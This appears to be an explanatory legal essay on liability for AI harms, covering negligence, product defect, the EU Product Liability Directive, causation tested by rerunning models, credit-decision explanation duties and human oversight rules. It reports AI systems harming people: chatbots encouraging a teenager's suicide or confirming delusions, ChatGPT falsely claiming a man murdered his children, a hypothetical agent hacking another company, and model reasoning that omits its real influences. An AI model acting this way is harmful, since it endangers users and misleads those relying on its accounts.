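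Whether a wrong dose is that type of accident depends on how often careful developers' models also give one. Suppose five developers supply equally popular pharmacy chatbots, and one developer is careless. Its chatbot gives 40 wrong doses in 10,000 answers, while each of the other four gives 4. The careless developer accounts for 40 of the 56 wrong doses, so a wrong dose is about 71 per cent likely to be the result of carelessness. If even careful developers could only get the number down to 30, the careless developer would account for 40 of 160 wrong doses, or 25 per cent, and the error alone would be weak evidence of carelessness.

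The judge in *Walters* was in a position more like the second. She had evidence that OpenAI led the industry in reducing false statements and that its model still made them. A claimant who wants to rely on the inference therefore needs to know how much ordinary precautions reduce the error. Comparative tests can show this even if nobody can explain how the error arises.

### Ramakrishnan's "behavioral malfunction"

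Ramakrishnan wants American courts to adopt a more specific rule for AI. If a model behaves in a clearly flawed way, he argues, the claimant should not need further evidence that its developer was careless. He suggests two ways of deciding what counts as such a malfunction:

- The model did something closely comparable to a human act that would be a serious wrong, such as a crime or an intentional tort.
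- The model violated a clear safety expectation of its user or of other people.

His main examples are a chatbot that encourages a user to commit suicide and one that confirms a psychotic user's delusions. He considers such behaviour strong evidence of negligence because the developer probably either failed to take a precaution that would have revealed a serious risk, or knew of the risk and released the model anyway.

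In the weaker form of the doctrine, the malfunction satisfies the claimant's burden of production. This means she has enough evidence to reach a jury, which may but need not find the developer negligent. In the stronger form, the judge also reverses the burden of persuasion, so the jury must find the developer negligent unless the developer shows that it probably was not. The difference matters most when the evidence is evenly balanced or missing. If neither side can show what testing the developer did, the claimant may still lose under the weaker form, but she wins on breach under the stronger one.

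One objection is that the public would learn less from litigation under the doctrine. Claimants who have to prove carelessness search for internal emails and evidence of skipped tests and overruled warnings, and what they find can damage a company's reputation more than the award does. Private lawsuits have helped to bring about car recalls in this way. If proving a malfunction were enough, claimants would have less reason to search.

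Ramakrishnan takes the objection seriously but has two answers. He thinks it may be wrong to make someone with a good claim bear extra cost and uncertainty so that other people can learn from her lawsuit. He also expects claimants to keep investigating, because evidence of serious wrongdoing can bring punitive damages and larger awards for suffering. The complaint in the Raine case, for example, alleges that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into one week to launch before a Google product. This is only an allegation, but it suggests that claimants look for such evidence when they have a financial incentive. That incentive would be weaker in a case like the pharmacy's, where the damages are modest and nobody suspects serious wrongdoing.

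The doctrine would also help claimants who cannot find an expert. Ramakrishnan points out that many specialists outside the frontier companies used to work for them, and some may still own shares. Independent testing organisations depend on the companies' goodwill for access to models. Qualified experts may therefore have reasons to refuse to testify.

The customer's case is borderline under the doctrine. A wrong volume is far less serious than a crime, but people can reasonably expect a pharmacy's chatbot to use the strength they have just typed. The developer would answer that everyone knows chatbots make mistakes, and that the website warned of them. If courts treated every mistake as a malfunction, the stronger form of the doctrine would come close to strict liability, although a developer could still avoid liability by proving that it took care. The inference of negligence is most convincing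 in cases like Ramakrishnan's examples, which are much more extreme.

### Defect: two American tests

Product liability focuses on the product rather than the developer's conduct. American law distinguishes defects in a product's design from manufacturing defects, in which one item departs from that design, as a cracked bottle does. The model's wrong dose is more likely a design defect, because every customer was using the same weights.

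Courts use two main tests for a defective design. Under the **consumer expectations test**, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. The customer could argue that anyone who types "50 mg per ml" expects an answer for that strength. According to Ramakrishnan, this is arguably the only truly strict test of design, but most of the cases courts cite for it involve obvious failures from which a jury could have inferred negligence anyway.

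Under the **risk-utility test**, judges and juries weigh a design's dangers against its benefits. In many states the claimant must also propose a reasonable alternative design that would have reduced the danger at an acceptable cost. The test is close to the Hand formula for negligence. The customer could propose that the chatbot read the strength back and pass the numbers to an ordinary calculator. She would need evidence of what this change costs and that it reduces wrong doses, but she would not have to explain the original error.

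If a claimant proposes an explainable model as the alternative, the defence can fairly reply that it may perform worse. Suppose a system of hand-written rules can justify every answer but often misreads customers' phrasing, and gives 120 wrong doses in 10,000 answers where the chatbot gives 40. Replacing the chatbot with this system would improve the explanations but triple the number of wrong doses. A jury applying the risk-utility test should reject that alternative, unless the explanations let pharmacists catch most of the extra errors.

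The reply is much weaker against the calculator, which would do one sum and leave the conversation to the model. Pointing to the model's general performance does not show that this part of the design was reasonable. Claimants should therefore propose the narrowest change that would have prevented the injury.

### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

US courts have not settled whether software counts as a product. Ramakrishnan cites a Missouri appeal court that treated the Lyft ride-hailing app as a product, while a California court held in 2023 that social media platforms were not products but allowed negligence claims to go ahead. A Florida court issued the first major ruling on a chatbot.

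Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he began using Character.AI, an app where people talk with chatbots that play characters. He became strongly attached to one chatbot and died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, its founders and Google. The defendants asked the court to dismiss her claims before trial, but in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida let most of them proceed.

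The defendants argued that the app was a service. Judge Conway held that it was a product so far as the claims arose from defects in the app, but not so far as they arose from its ideas or expressions. American courts generally do not treat words and ideas as products. Garcia had complained about some of the chatbots' messages, but also that the app did not confirm users' ages, gave them no way to report problems or exclude indecent content, and made its characters imitate human mannerisms. The judge reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of these alleged design defects.

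Anyone can see from the outside whether an app checks ages, so Garcia did not need to explain why the model generated any particular message. The pharmacy's customer could likewise frame her claim as being about a missing check on the strength rather than a false sentence.

On negligence, the defendants argued that they owed the boy no duty. Garcia's lawyers conceded that the company had no physical custody of him, and cited no authority for basing a duty on its control over the app. The judge instead found a duty because the defendants, by releasing the app, had created a foreseeable risk that they were "in a position to control", and she did not require them to be able to control each message.

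The ruling has limited weight as a precedent, and the case was dismissed before a jury could consider causation, the hardest question. When she ruled, the judge had to assume that the claimant's allegations were true, so nobody had yet proved that the app was defective or that it had contributed to the death. She also said only that she was not prepared "at this stage" to treat the chatbot's output as speech protected by the First Amendment. Nolan (2026) reported in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* that the companies agreed in principle in January 2026 to settle several such cases. According to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, the court then dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or reopen the case.

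Even if courts follow the Florida ruling, product liability will leave gaps. Ramakrishnan notes that it covers only products that somebody has sold or distributed. If an agent that a company uses internally breaks into another company's computers, the victim would have to rely on negligence or some other claim.

### The EU's Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) lists software as a product, which settles the first of these questions. It covers death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to private property and the loss of private data. As under the English Act, liability is strict and depends on the safety people are entitled to expect, but a product is also defective if it lacks the safety the law requires.

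It is less certain that a wrong answer makes the software defective. In *VI v KRONE*, a 2021 case under the previous directive, an Austrian newspaper had mistakenly told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes. The EU Court of Justice held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A developer could compare its chatbot to the newspaper. The customer would answer that, unlike a newspaper, the software took in her details and processed them wrongly. Her argument seems stronger, but no court has yet decided the point under the new rules.

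The claimant still has to prove defect, damage and causation. Several articles make that easier:

- **Disclosure (Article 9).** Once the claimant has made her claim plausible, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence "at the defendant's disposal". The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. It can also require the defendant to present the evidence in an understandable form.
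- **Presumed defect (Article 10(2)).** The court presumes a defect if the defendant fails to disclose that evidence, if the product breached a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent such harm, or if an "obvious malfunction" in ordinary or foreseeable use caused the damage.
- **Presumed causation (Article 10(3)).** If the product is defective and the damage is of a kind typical of that defect, the court presumes that one caused the other.
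- **Excessive difficulty (Article 10(4)).** If the claimant still faces excessive difficulties, in particular because of technical or scientific complexity, the court presumes defect, causation or both, as long as she shows that what she cannot fully prove is likely.

The defendant can rebut all of these presumptions.

Under Article 9, a developer would have to hand over test results, complaints and records of the filters it considered, and perhaps organise them, but it would not have to produce an explanation that nobody has. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) interprets the directive as anticipating that defendants may have to compile evidence into a comprehensible presentation. Ordering a developer to start a research project on the model's activations would go much further, and a judge would find it hard to justify as disclosure.

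The last presumption seems designed for opaque models, but a claimant cannot invoke it just by calling the model a black box. She must show that the difficulty of proof remains after disclosure and that her version is likely. The presumption would help her most in countries such as Germany, where a judge must ordinarily be convinced that a fact is true. The directive does not apply in England, but the presumption would add less there anyway, because a judge need only find a fact more probable than not. In the pharmacy case, ten reports of the same confusion between bottles might be enough to show that a defect is likely.

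Under the directive, a product is within the manufacturer's control if, among other things, the manufacturer can still supply software updates for it, whether or not it can predict or steer each output. A manufacturer can normally escape liability by proving that the defect probably did not exist when it put the product on the market. It loses that defence if the defect comes from software, or from the lack of an update needed for safety, and that cause was within its control. A developer that runs a chatbot on its own servers will therefore find it hard to argue that a fault arose only later.

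Article 11(1)(e) protects a manufacturer if the "objective state of scientific and technical knowledge" did not allow anyone to discover the defect. A defect that nobody can explain may still fall outside this defence, because the test is whether it could have been discovered. For example, a tester with a list of dosage questions could have discovered that the chatbot confuses the two bottles, even if nobody knows why it does. A developer cannot rely on the defence just because it never looked. The defence fits better where a failure appears only in circumstances that no known method of testing would have covered. Because the article also refers to the period in which the product remains within the manufacturer's control, a developer that keeps updating its model probably has to keep up with new methods of testing.

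Under Article 7(3), a product is not defective merely because a better one exists or comes later. So the customer cannot prove a defect just by showing that this year's model gives fewer wrong doses than last year's.

She would also have a choice of defendants. Anyone who presents themselves as a product's manufacturer by putting their name on it counts as its manufacturer, so a pharmacy that brands the chatbot as its own may be liable alongside the developer. If the pharmacy had carelessly switched off a filter, the developer's liability to her for a defective model would not be reduced, though the two companies could dispute afterwards who pays. Her own fault could reduce her compensation.

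### Which countries are ready?

Member states must write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and the new rules cover only products that reach the market or enter service from that day onwards. Earlier products stay under the old rules, so courts will not decide cases under the new ones for some time.

A Reed Smith survey published in August listed Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania as having finished transposing the EU Product Liability Directive. Twelve other states had draft legislation, and the German, Dutch and Slovak bills were already before parliament. Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known progress. Slovakia has since finished too, according to Wolf Theiss' *EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026*, which covers central and south-eastern Europe. In late November, the tracker still listed Austria, Bulgaria, the Czech Republic, Poland and Romania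 as unfinished.

If a state misses the deadline, a claimant there generally cannot enforce the directive directly against a private company. She would have to rely on existing national law, which judges must interpret in line with the directive as far as they can. Bulgaria's draft avoids part of the problem by applying to products placed on the market after 8 December, even if parliament adopts it after that date.

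The rules will differ between EU states. The directive allows states to depart from the defence for undiscoverable defects, and Reed Smith reports that Finland will continue to exclude it while Germany keeps it for most products. Finland and Sweden have also proposed wording that makes "excessive difficulties" easier to show. The directive does not expressly permit states to vary that threshold, so the EU Court of Justice may have to decide whether they can.

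### Causation: the breach has to matter

In negligence, the customer has to connect her injury to the developer's breach, not just to the chatbot's answer. If the breach was skipping a round of testing, she must show that the testing would have led the developer to change the model, and that the change would have prevented the wrong dose. Weil considers this a serious obstacle because nobody can trace the causes through the model, and he sees it as a reason for strict liability.

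Ramakrishnan replies that American courts often relax the rules of proof when a whole class of deserving claimants would otherwise fail. For example, when a manufacturer has failed to give a warning, courts may apply a "heeding presumption" that the injured person would have followed it, which she could hardly prove. Another example is *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), in which a woman developed a fatal lung disease after a prescription error led her to take twice the maximum dose of a drug. Judge Guido Calabresi ruled that if an act is negligent because it increases the chance of a certain kind of accident, and that kind of accident happens, a court may find that the negligence caused it.

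On that approach, the pharmacy's customer would have a good chance of reaching a jury. Leaving out a check on the medicine's strength is careless because customers may get the dose for the wrong bottle, which is what happened to her. Ramakrishnan admits that Calabresi's version of the rule is especially generous to claimants. He adds that judges tend to be more lenient about causation when the evidence of carelessness is strong, so a claimant who can prove a clear breach may need less proof that it caused the harm.

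English courts start from the but-for test, and the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce expects it to be enough in most AI cases. In its draft statement, the Taskforce accepted that opacity could make causation hard to prove, but described such problems as "neither more severe nor different in kind" than those in other fields, according to Mishcon de Reya. The final statement of July 2026 also discusses "material contribution to damage", a principle under which a defendant may be liable for contributing to a harm even if it would have happened anyway.

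*New tech old law part 2* (Bishop and Richards-Gaskin, 2026) describes the Taskforce's example of two waste plants, one run by people and the other by an AI system. Both negligently discharge the same amount into a river, and together they push the pollution above a threshold. Suppose instead that there are three plants, each discharging 6 tonnes, and the threshold is 10. Any two would be enough to exceed it, so the river would have been polluted even if one of the three had discharged nothing. The but-for test would therefore excuse all three, while material contribution allows a court to hold each of them liable.

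According to Mills & Reeve, the Taskforce sees no reason why courts could not use this principle for AI harms where the but-for test is impractical. It could help someone harmed by several companies' systems together, for example if three apps each led her to take a little too much of the same medicine. It would help the pharmacy's customer less, because nobody knows whether the missing safeguard would have changed one answer, and she would still have to show that its absence contributed to her harm.

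Long supply chains create a further problem. Suppose the developer should have warned the pharmacy that its model confused the two bottles. The developer may argue that the pharmacy would have ignored the warning, so the failure to warn made no difference. Canada's Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in *Hollis v Dow Corning* (1995), where the maker of a breast implant had not properly warned doctors that it might rupture. The patient did not have to prove that her surgeon would have passed the warning on. Deka Chambers' *You could be liable for not using AI* (2026) reports that the Taskforce cites this case as an example of how liability can divide between a doctor and a supplier. The decision does not bind English judges, but if they followed it, a company in the chain could not escape liability by arguing that the other would probably have been careless anyway.

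Developers of general-purpose models are further from the injury, but the Taskforce expects them to be protected only from liability for unforeseeable harm, according to Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified*. The pharmacy's mistake does not necessarily excuse the developer, since one injury can have several but-for causes. If the developer's extra training and the pharmacy's filter would each have prevented the wrong dose, both omissions were causes.

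### Running the conversation again

Courts usually have to guess what would have happened if a defendant had been more careful. With a language model, an expert can often try it:

1. Restore the version of the model that the customer used, with the same settings, instructions and database.
2. Enter her side of the conversation, and have the chatbot answer 100 times.
3. Add the missing safeguard, change nothing else, and collect another 100 answers.
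4. Have someone who does not know which version produced each answer count the harmful ones.

Suppose 12 of the answers are harmful without the safeguard and 3 with it. The safeguard would have prevented 9 of the 12, so the probability that its absence caused the harm is

(12 − 3) / 12 = 75%

The probability is more than 50 per cent, so on these figures the customer has proved causation on the balance of probabilities. If there are 8 harmful answers with the safeguard, the probability is (12 − 8) / 12, or about 33 per cent, and she has not proved causation. In general, a claimant has to show that the safeguard would have cut the rate of harmful answers by more than half. Courts have dealt with the same arithmetic in claims over toxic substances, where experts ask whether exposure more than doubled the risk of a disease.

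The expert doesn't need a theory of why the model made the mistake or evidence from inside the network. If the developer should have filtered the chatbot's answers, the expert can run the original answer through that filter and see whether it gets through, without rerunning the model. Reruns are more useful for safeguards that change what the model writes, such as better training or instructions.

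The formula assumes that the safeguard never turns a good answer into a harmful one. If it sometimes does, it must have prevented more of the original errors than the formula counts, so the result is too low and understates the claimant's case.

Judges may also hesitate to decide one person's case on percentages. In *Sienkiewicz v Greif* (2011), several judges of the UK Supreme Court were uneasy about using statistics on groups of people to decide what had made one woman ill. Reruns are better evidence than group statistics because they repeat the claimant's own conversation. But they cannot show whether the original answer was one of the 9 that the safeguard would have prevented or one of the 3 that it would not.

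An all-or-nothing rule can also produce odd results over many cases. Suppose 120 people suffer injuries from a chatbot and the probability of causation is 33 per cent for each. The safeguard would have spared about 40 of them, but none can recover under the ordinary test. If the probability is 75 per cent, all 120 recover in full, although about 30 would have been injured anyway. A judge following Calabresi might also let a jury hear the claims at 33 per cent, but the developer would then present that figure to the jury.

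### When the test proves little

With only 100 runs, chance can easily distort the results. The table shows roughly how far the true probability could be from the estimate, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level.

| Runs of each version | Harmful answers fall from 12% to 3% (estimate 75%) | Harmful answers fall from 12% to 8% (estimate 33%) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 14% to 93% | 0% to 72% |
| 1,000 | 63% to 83% | 13% to 49% |
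| 10,000 | 72% to 78% | 27% to 39% |

With 100 runs, neither result reliably shows which side of 50 per cent the true figure is on, but with 1,000 runs both do. Generating a thousand short answers about a dose takes little time or computing, so an expert has little excuse for stopping at 100. Repeating an agent's two-day task, or studying an error that happens once in 100,000 runs, would take much more.

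**Retired versions.** Developers replace models often, and the pharmacy may have changed its instructions since the injury, so a test on the current model may give very different results from a test on the version the customer used. The expert needs the old database and filters as well as the old weights. A customer who expects to sue should therefore immediately ask the developer and the pharmacy to preserve everything. If the safeguard is extra training, somebody also has to train the old model that way, and the two sides may disagree about how a reasonable developer would have done it.

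**Missing logs.** Without the exact conversation, the expert has to guess what the customer typed, and a small change of wording may change the error rate. She could try 50 plausible versions and report the range. If the probability exceeds 50 per cent in all of them, the missing log hardly matters. A&O Shearman list record-keeping among the practical safeguards for companies that expect disputes over AI, but records help claimants too. Ramakrishnan notes that a developer that runs a model on its own servers can log how people use it, but when a developer publishes the weights, victims often cannot show which model somebody used. The causation requirement therefore gives developers a reason to publish the weights, which is the riskier kind of release. The EU's presumption of defect does not fully solve this, because a company that never kept a log has none to withhold.

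The expert can rerun the model with the safeguard in place, but can't test how the customer would have responded. Suppose the safeguard would have replaced the wrong dose with a referral to a pharmacist in 75 per cent of cases, and there is a 60 per cent chance that she would have waited for one instead of guessing. The probability that the safeguard would have prevented her injury is then 0.75 × 0.6, or 45 per cent, and she narrowly loses because she must show that it was more likely than not. Under a heeding presumption, the court would assume that she would have waited unless the developer showed otherwise, so the probability would be 75 per cent and she would win.

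The customer's own choices after the wrong answer may also matter, because the Taskforce would let courts reduce damages for a user's carelessness. Its example, as Mishcon de Reya describe it, is someone who follows an AI-planned route knowing that it is hazardous and that a safer one exists. Mills & Reeve add that private individuals are less likely than businesses to count as negligent. A customer who trusted a pharmacy's chatbot about a volume she couldn't easily check would probably still recover full damages.

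Long conversations are much harder to repeat. In the pharmacy case, the customer's question is fixed and only the answer varies. But over months of talking to a companion chatbot, each of the user's messages depends on the chatbot's earlier ones, so an expert who changed an early reply would have to invent everything the user would have written afterwards. In the Raine case, OpenAI alleges in its answer to the complaint that the teenager was already mentally ill. Reruns could show how often the chatbot would have sent a harmful message to someone who wrote what he wrote, and how often a safeguard would have stopped it, but a court would need evidence about him to decide whether he would have lived.

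## Where does the law itself demand explanation or human control?

To win damages for the wrong dose, the pharmacy's customer has to prove an injury, but she doesn't have to explain the chatbot's answer. Some other laws make explanation, human supervision, correction or disclosure a condition of using certain systems. A company can break these laws without injuring anybody.

### Reasons for a decision

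A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated the customer's credit as insufficient. An Austrian court found that the agency had infringed the GDPR by failing to give the customer "meaningful information about the logic involved", or at least by failing to explain properly why it could not.

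Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in the automated decisions covered by Article 22. These are decisions made without meaningful human involvement that have legal or similarly serious effects. A company may use them only if they are necessary for a contract, legislation authorises them or the person explicitly consents. In its 2023 SCHUFA judgment, the EU Court of Justice held that a credit agency's calculation of a score can itself be such a decision if the lender relies heavily on the score. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* points out that SCHUFA left open how much the agency then has to explain.

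The Court of Justice of the European Union answered that question in the Austrian case, C-203/22, on 27 February 2025. According to its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the agency must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which personal data it used and how. The Court suggested that the agency might tell the customer how far different data would have changed the result. Handing over the algorithm would not be enough, because the explanation must be concise and intelligible. If the agency thinks the information contains trade secrets, it must give that information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the customer may see.

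The words "actually applied" come close to requiring a faithful explanation, but of data and criteria rather than weights. A diagram of a network's circuits would probably fail for the same reason as the bare algorithm. Orgad and colleagues see a similar problem in medicine, where a radiologist needs to know whether a diagnosis relied on clinically relevant features and cannot learn this from a list of pixels. They call translating internal signals into meaningful concepts a critical bottleneck.

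Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people seriously affected by certain decisions the right to ask the deployer what role the AI system played and what the main elements of the decision were. The right covers decisions based on AI output in most of the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including credit scoring and recruitment. It can apply even if a human made the final decision. It applies only where EU law does not already provide an equivalent right.

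In May 2026, the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone the rules for these high-risk uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The postponement covers the rules that define which systems are high-risk, so people probably cannot rely on Article 86 before that date. The GDPR rights already apply.

### American credit law

Since the 1970s, American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit. Under the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, a lender generally has 30 days to notify the applicant. It must either state the specific, principal reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. Saying that she failed to reach the qualifying score is not enough.

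The official commentary, CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, requires the reasons a lender gives for refusing credit to accurately describe the factors it actually considered or scored. The lender does not have to say how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For example, it can list "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short. The lender must disclose a principal reason for the refusal even if its relevance is unclear, such as the age of the applicant's car.

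The bureau used to have specific guidance on complex models. Under CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), lenders' failure to understand their own methods was no defence. A second circular called for more detailed reasons. According to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB calls for increased specificity and accuracy on reasons for credit denials* (2023), a lender that cut someone's credit limit because of where she shopped probably could not just write "purchasing history" and would have to name the type of shop or goods.

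CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* shows that the bureau withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025. They were among 67 guidance documents withdrawn that day, and the National Consumer Law Center's *Federal Agency Interpretation* notes that the bureau did not question the content of any of them. Liput (2026), in *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices*, reports a new "Circular 2026-03" on the same subject, but this may be a mistaken reference to the withdrawn Circular 2022-03.

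The duty to give reasons comes from the statute and the regulation, not from the circulars. The bureau amended the regulation in 2026, but Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* lists three changes, none of which concerns that duty. The most important one removes liability for lending practices that disadvantage a protected group without intent to discriminate. Lenders therefore still have to give accurate reasons, but they have less official guidance on what counts as accurate for a complex model.

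Crosman (2026) reports in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* that from 1 January 2027, banks in Colorado must disclose their use of AI in decisions that affect customers. A bank that refuses a loan will have to show the customer all the data the AI used and give her a way to correct mistakes. Colorado has since adopted rules that extend its definition of financial services to loan servicing and debt collection, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026).

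### One refused loan

Suppose a woman earns €3,000 a month, spends €1,200 of it repaying debts and has missed two payments. She applies for a loan from a lender whose scorecard awards points for four factors. She needs 600 points and gets 495.

| Factor | Her points | Average of applicants who just passed | Her shortfall | Average of all applicants | Her shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debts compared with income | 110 | 170 | 60 | 160 | 50 |
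| Missed payments | 120 | 165 | 45 | 180 | 60 |
| Time in current job | 120 | 130 | 10 | 125 | 5 |
| Length of credit history | 145 | 140 | −5 | 150 | 5 |
| Total | 495 | 605 | 110 | 615 | 120 |

Under the American commentary, a lender may use either comparison to choose the principal reasons. Both give her debts and her missed payments, but in opposite order. So even for a simple scorecard, the "main reason" depends partly on which comparison the lender uses.

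In the United States, a lender refusing credit could send a notice that states the refusal, gives "debts compared with income" and "missed payments" as the reasons, and includes the required details about the lender, its regulator and the ban on discrimination. If the lender used a credit report, it would also have to disclose that.

A European explanation would need to say more about how the lender used her data. A sensible version would contain:

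- the fact that the lender refused the loan automatically because she scored 495 and needed 600;
- the figures it used for her income, debts, missed payments, job and credit history, and where it got them;
- the points she received for each factor;
- what would have changed the result;
- how to correct an error, put her side of the case and ask for a person to review the decision.

The fourth item requires some care, because telling her only to reduce her debts would mislead her. If she had spent only €600 a month on debts, she would have received 170 points for that factor and 555 in total. If she had instead never missed a payment, she would have received 170 points for that factor and 545 in total. She would have been refused in either case, but with both changes she would have scored 605 and got the loan.

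The lender can write all of this from its inputs, criteria and records, without knowing why people with high debts tend to default.

### The same loan without a scorecard

Now suppose the lender uses a neural network that estimates the risk of default and refuses anyone whose risk is above 8 per cent. The network puts the woman's risk at 12 per cent. The estimate would be 9 per cent if her debts were lower, 10 per cent if she had missed no payments, and 5 per cent if both were true.

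How much of the difference comes from her debts? If the lender changes the debts first, they account for 3 percentage points and the missed payments for the other 4. If it changes the missed payments first, they account for 2 points and the debts for 5. A common method, the Shapley value, takes the average over both orders:

debts: (3 + 5) / 2 = 4 points

missed payments: (2 + 4) / 2 = 3 points

The lender can calculate this by changing the inputs and recording the outputs, without examining the network's internals. But the result depends on which alternative figures it chooses for comparison. Reg Report's *CFPB ponders fit between AI and adverse action notices under ECOA* (2020) reports that the bureau saw uncertainty here. The bureau's examples of how to select reasons date from 1982, and it wanted to explore how accurate explanation methods were for deep learning.

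A large language model poses a harder problem because it has no short list of inputs. Suppose the lender gives one the whole application, including bank statements and a covering letter, and asks for a decision. The model refuses the loan in 90 of 100 runs. With lower debts it refuses in 40, and with a different postcode in 65. A notice that mentioned only the debts might omit a principal reason, and the lender would know about the postcode only if it had tested for it. Wording, the order of the documents or the woman's spelling might also matter. Asking the model for its reasons wouldn't solve this, since its written reasoning can omit what influenced the answer.

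Today's techniques therefore cannot reliably give complete reasons for a decision that a language model makes freely from such a file. Rerunning the model can show that some factors mattered, and a court might accept the results as a description of the principles applied, but a lender that relied on this would be taking a considerable risk.

The lender could avoid most of that risk by using the language model only to copy the figures into a form and using the scorecard to make the decision. The model might still misread €120 as €1,200, but the woman would see the wrong figure in her explanation and could have it corrected. In this case, a duty to explain mostly affects which system the lender chooses, and the lender can meet it without anyone solving interpretability first.

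### A person who can intervene

Articles 13 and 14 of the AI Act require the provider of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively, and to supply instructions that describe its accuracy, its limitations and the supervision it needs. The people overseeing the system must be able to interpret and override its output, and to stop the system. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with suitable competence, training and authority, and to keep any system logs it controls for at least six months.

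These duties have been postponed to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as lifts.

Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, objects that laws like this require a person to be present but don't ensure that she can do the job. People trust machines too readily. In a 2016 experiment, a robot that had already malfunctioned guided people through a simulated fire, and all of them followed it towards a blocked exit instead of taking a marked safe route. People also lose concentration when they watch a system that usually works.

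The overseer may then take the blame for the system's failure, as a "liability sponge". In 2018, a self-driving Uber car in Arizona misclassified a pedestrian and killed her. The safety driver had been streaming a television programme. Uber reached a civil settlement with the victim's family, while prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide. The driver was inattentive, but Htin argues that inattention is a predictable result of asking someone to watch a mostly reliable machine for hours.

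Social workers who use predictive software face a similar problem, because people blame them for ignoring the data if they override it and a child is hurt, and for any discrimination that results if they follow it.

Article 14 of the AI Act refers to automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much, and the Act requires deployers to train the people who oversee the system. But it sets no minimum time for each case and no share of errors that overseers must catch. A loan officer who has to approve 400 recommendations in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each.

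Under Article 22 of the GDPR, a loan officer's signature alone shouldn't turn an automated decision into a human one. A lender could test whether its oversight works by mixing 100 loan refusals it knows are wrong into the officers' ordinary work. The oversight is useful if they overturn 85 of them, but if they overturn only 15, they are mostly just signing off on the automated decisions. Such a test also makes it harder to blame one officer for an error that nearly all of them would have missed.

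Htin suggests several improvements. Judges who use software to assess an offender's risk could write down their own reasons before they see its score, and then reconcile the two. A lending system could show when an application is unlike its training data and highlight the data that most influenced its recommendation. Staff could practise on cases where the system fails. Htin would treat using a "black box" without such aids in high-stakes work as a breach of duty. Making highlighting part of that duty goes too far, since a misleading highlight could make a loan officer trust a wrong recommendation even more.

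He also argues that when a model detects tumours no doctor can see, the burden of checking its answers "approaches infinity", so the Hand formula breaks down. A doctor may be unable to check such an answer by looking at the scan, but the hospital can compare a sample of the model's findings with biopsies, which is a finite burden.

A company can meet most of these duties for a large language model today without understanding the model's internals, if someone reviews the output before it takes effect. Article 13 requires information about a system's ability to explain its output only "where applicable", so the Act does not require a complete explanation.

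Agents are harder to supervise. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) defines an agentic system partly as one that people check much less often than it acts. The paper lists "approval fatigue" among the problems of asking a person to approve an agent's actions. If an agent asks for permission 300 times a day, its supervisor will probably stop reading the requests. A company could instead require approval only for steps that are hard to reverse, such as paying out a loan, and use access limits for the rest.

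### Correcting what a model says about someone

Personal data must also be accurate under the GDPR. Article 5(1)(d) requires companies to take every reasonable step to erase or correct inaccurate data without delay, and Article 16 lets people demand a correction. Correcting the data is easy in the loan example. If the missed payments belonged to someone with the same name as the applicant, the lender corrects the record and runs the scorecard again. The applicant would then score 545 and still be refused, but the refusal would be based on accurate data.

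A chatbot may make a false statement that doesn't come from any stored record. In April 2024 noyb, an Austrian privacy organisation, filed a complaint against OpenAI on behalf of a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI replied that it could not correct the date and could block it only by also blocking other information about the person.

A second complaint, filed in Norway in March 2025, concerned a much more serious error. ChatGPT had told Arve Hjalmar Holmen that he had been convicted of murdering two of his children. It mixed this false claim with correct details, including his home town and the number of his children. ChatGPT stopped repeating the story after OpenAI connected it to web search, but noyb argued that the false information might still be in the model.

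Neither complaint appears to have led to a published decision on whether a company has to correct the model itself or only its output. If changing the output is enough, developers can filter the false claim, give the model a correct source to consult, and ask about the person in hundreds of wordings to see whether the claim returns. These steps require only inputs, outputs and a record of the complaint. However, a filter that recognises only a name may also block true statements about other people who share it.

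If the law requires a correction in the weights, the developer faces the same difficulty as with memorised song lyrics, because it cannot prove that no trace remains. A regulator that insisted on proof would in effect require the developer to withdraw the model. The duty to take "every reasonable step" is a more workable standard, although Article 16 contains no such qualification.

### Publishing safety practices

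California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers catastrophic risks from the most powerful models. It defines these mainly as risks that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Large developers must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing these risks. They must also publish a report when they release a new model, and normally have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state.

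New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, imposes duties similar to California's but allows only 72 hours for reporting an incident. The version that the state legislature passed in June 2025 would also have prohibited releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which would have made a degree of control a condition of release. Later amendments replaced that prohibition with a requirement, like California's, that developers disclose how they try to achieve such control.

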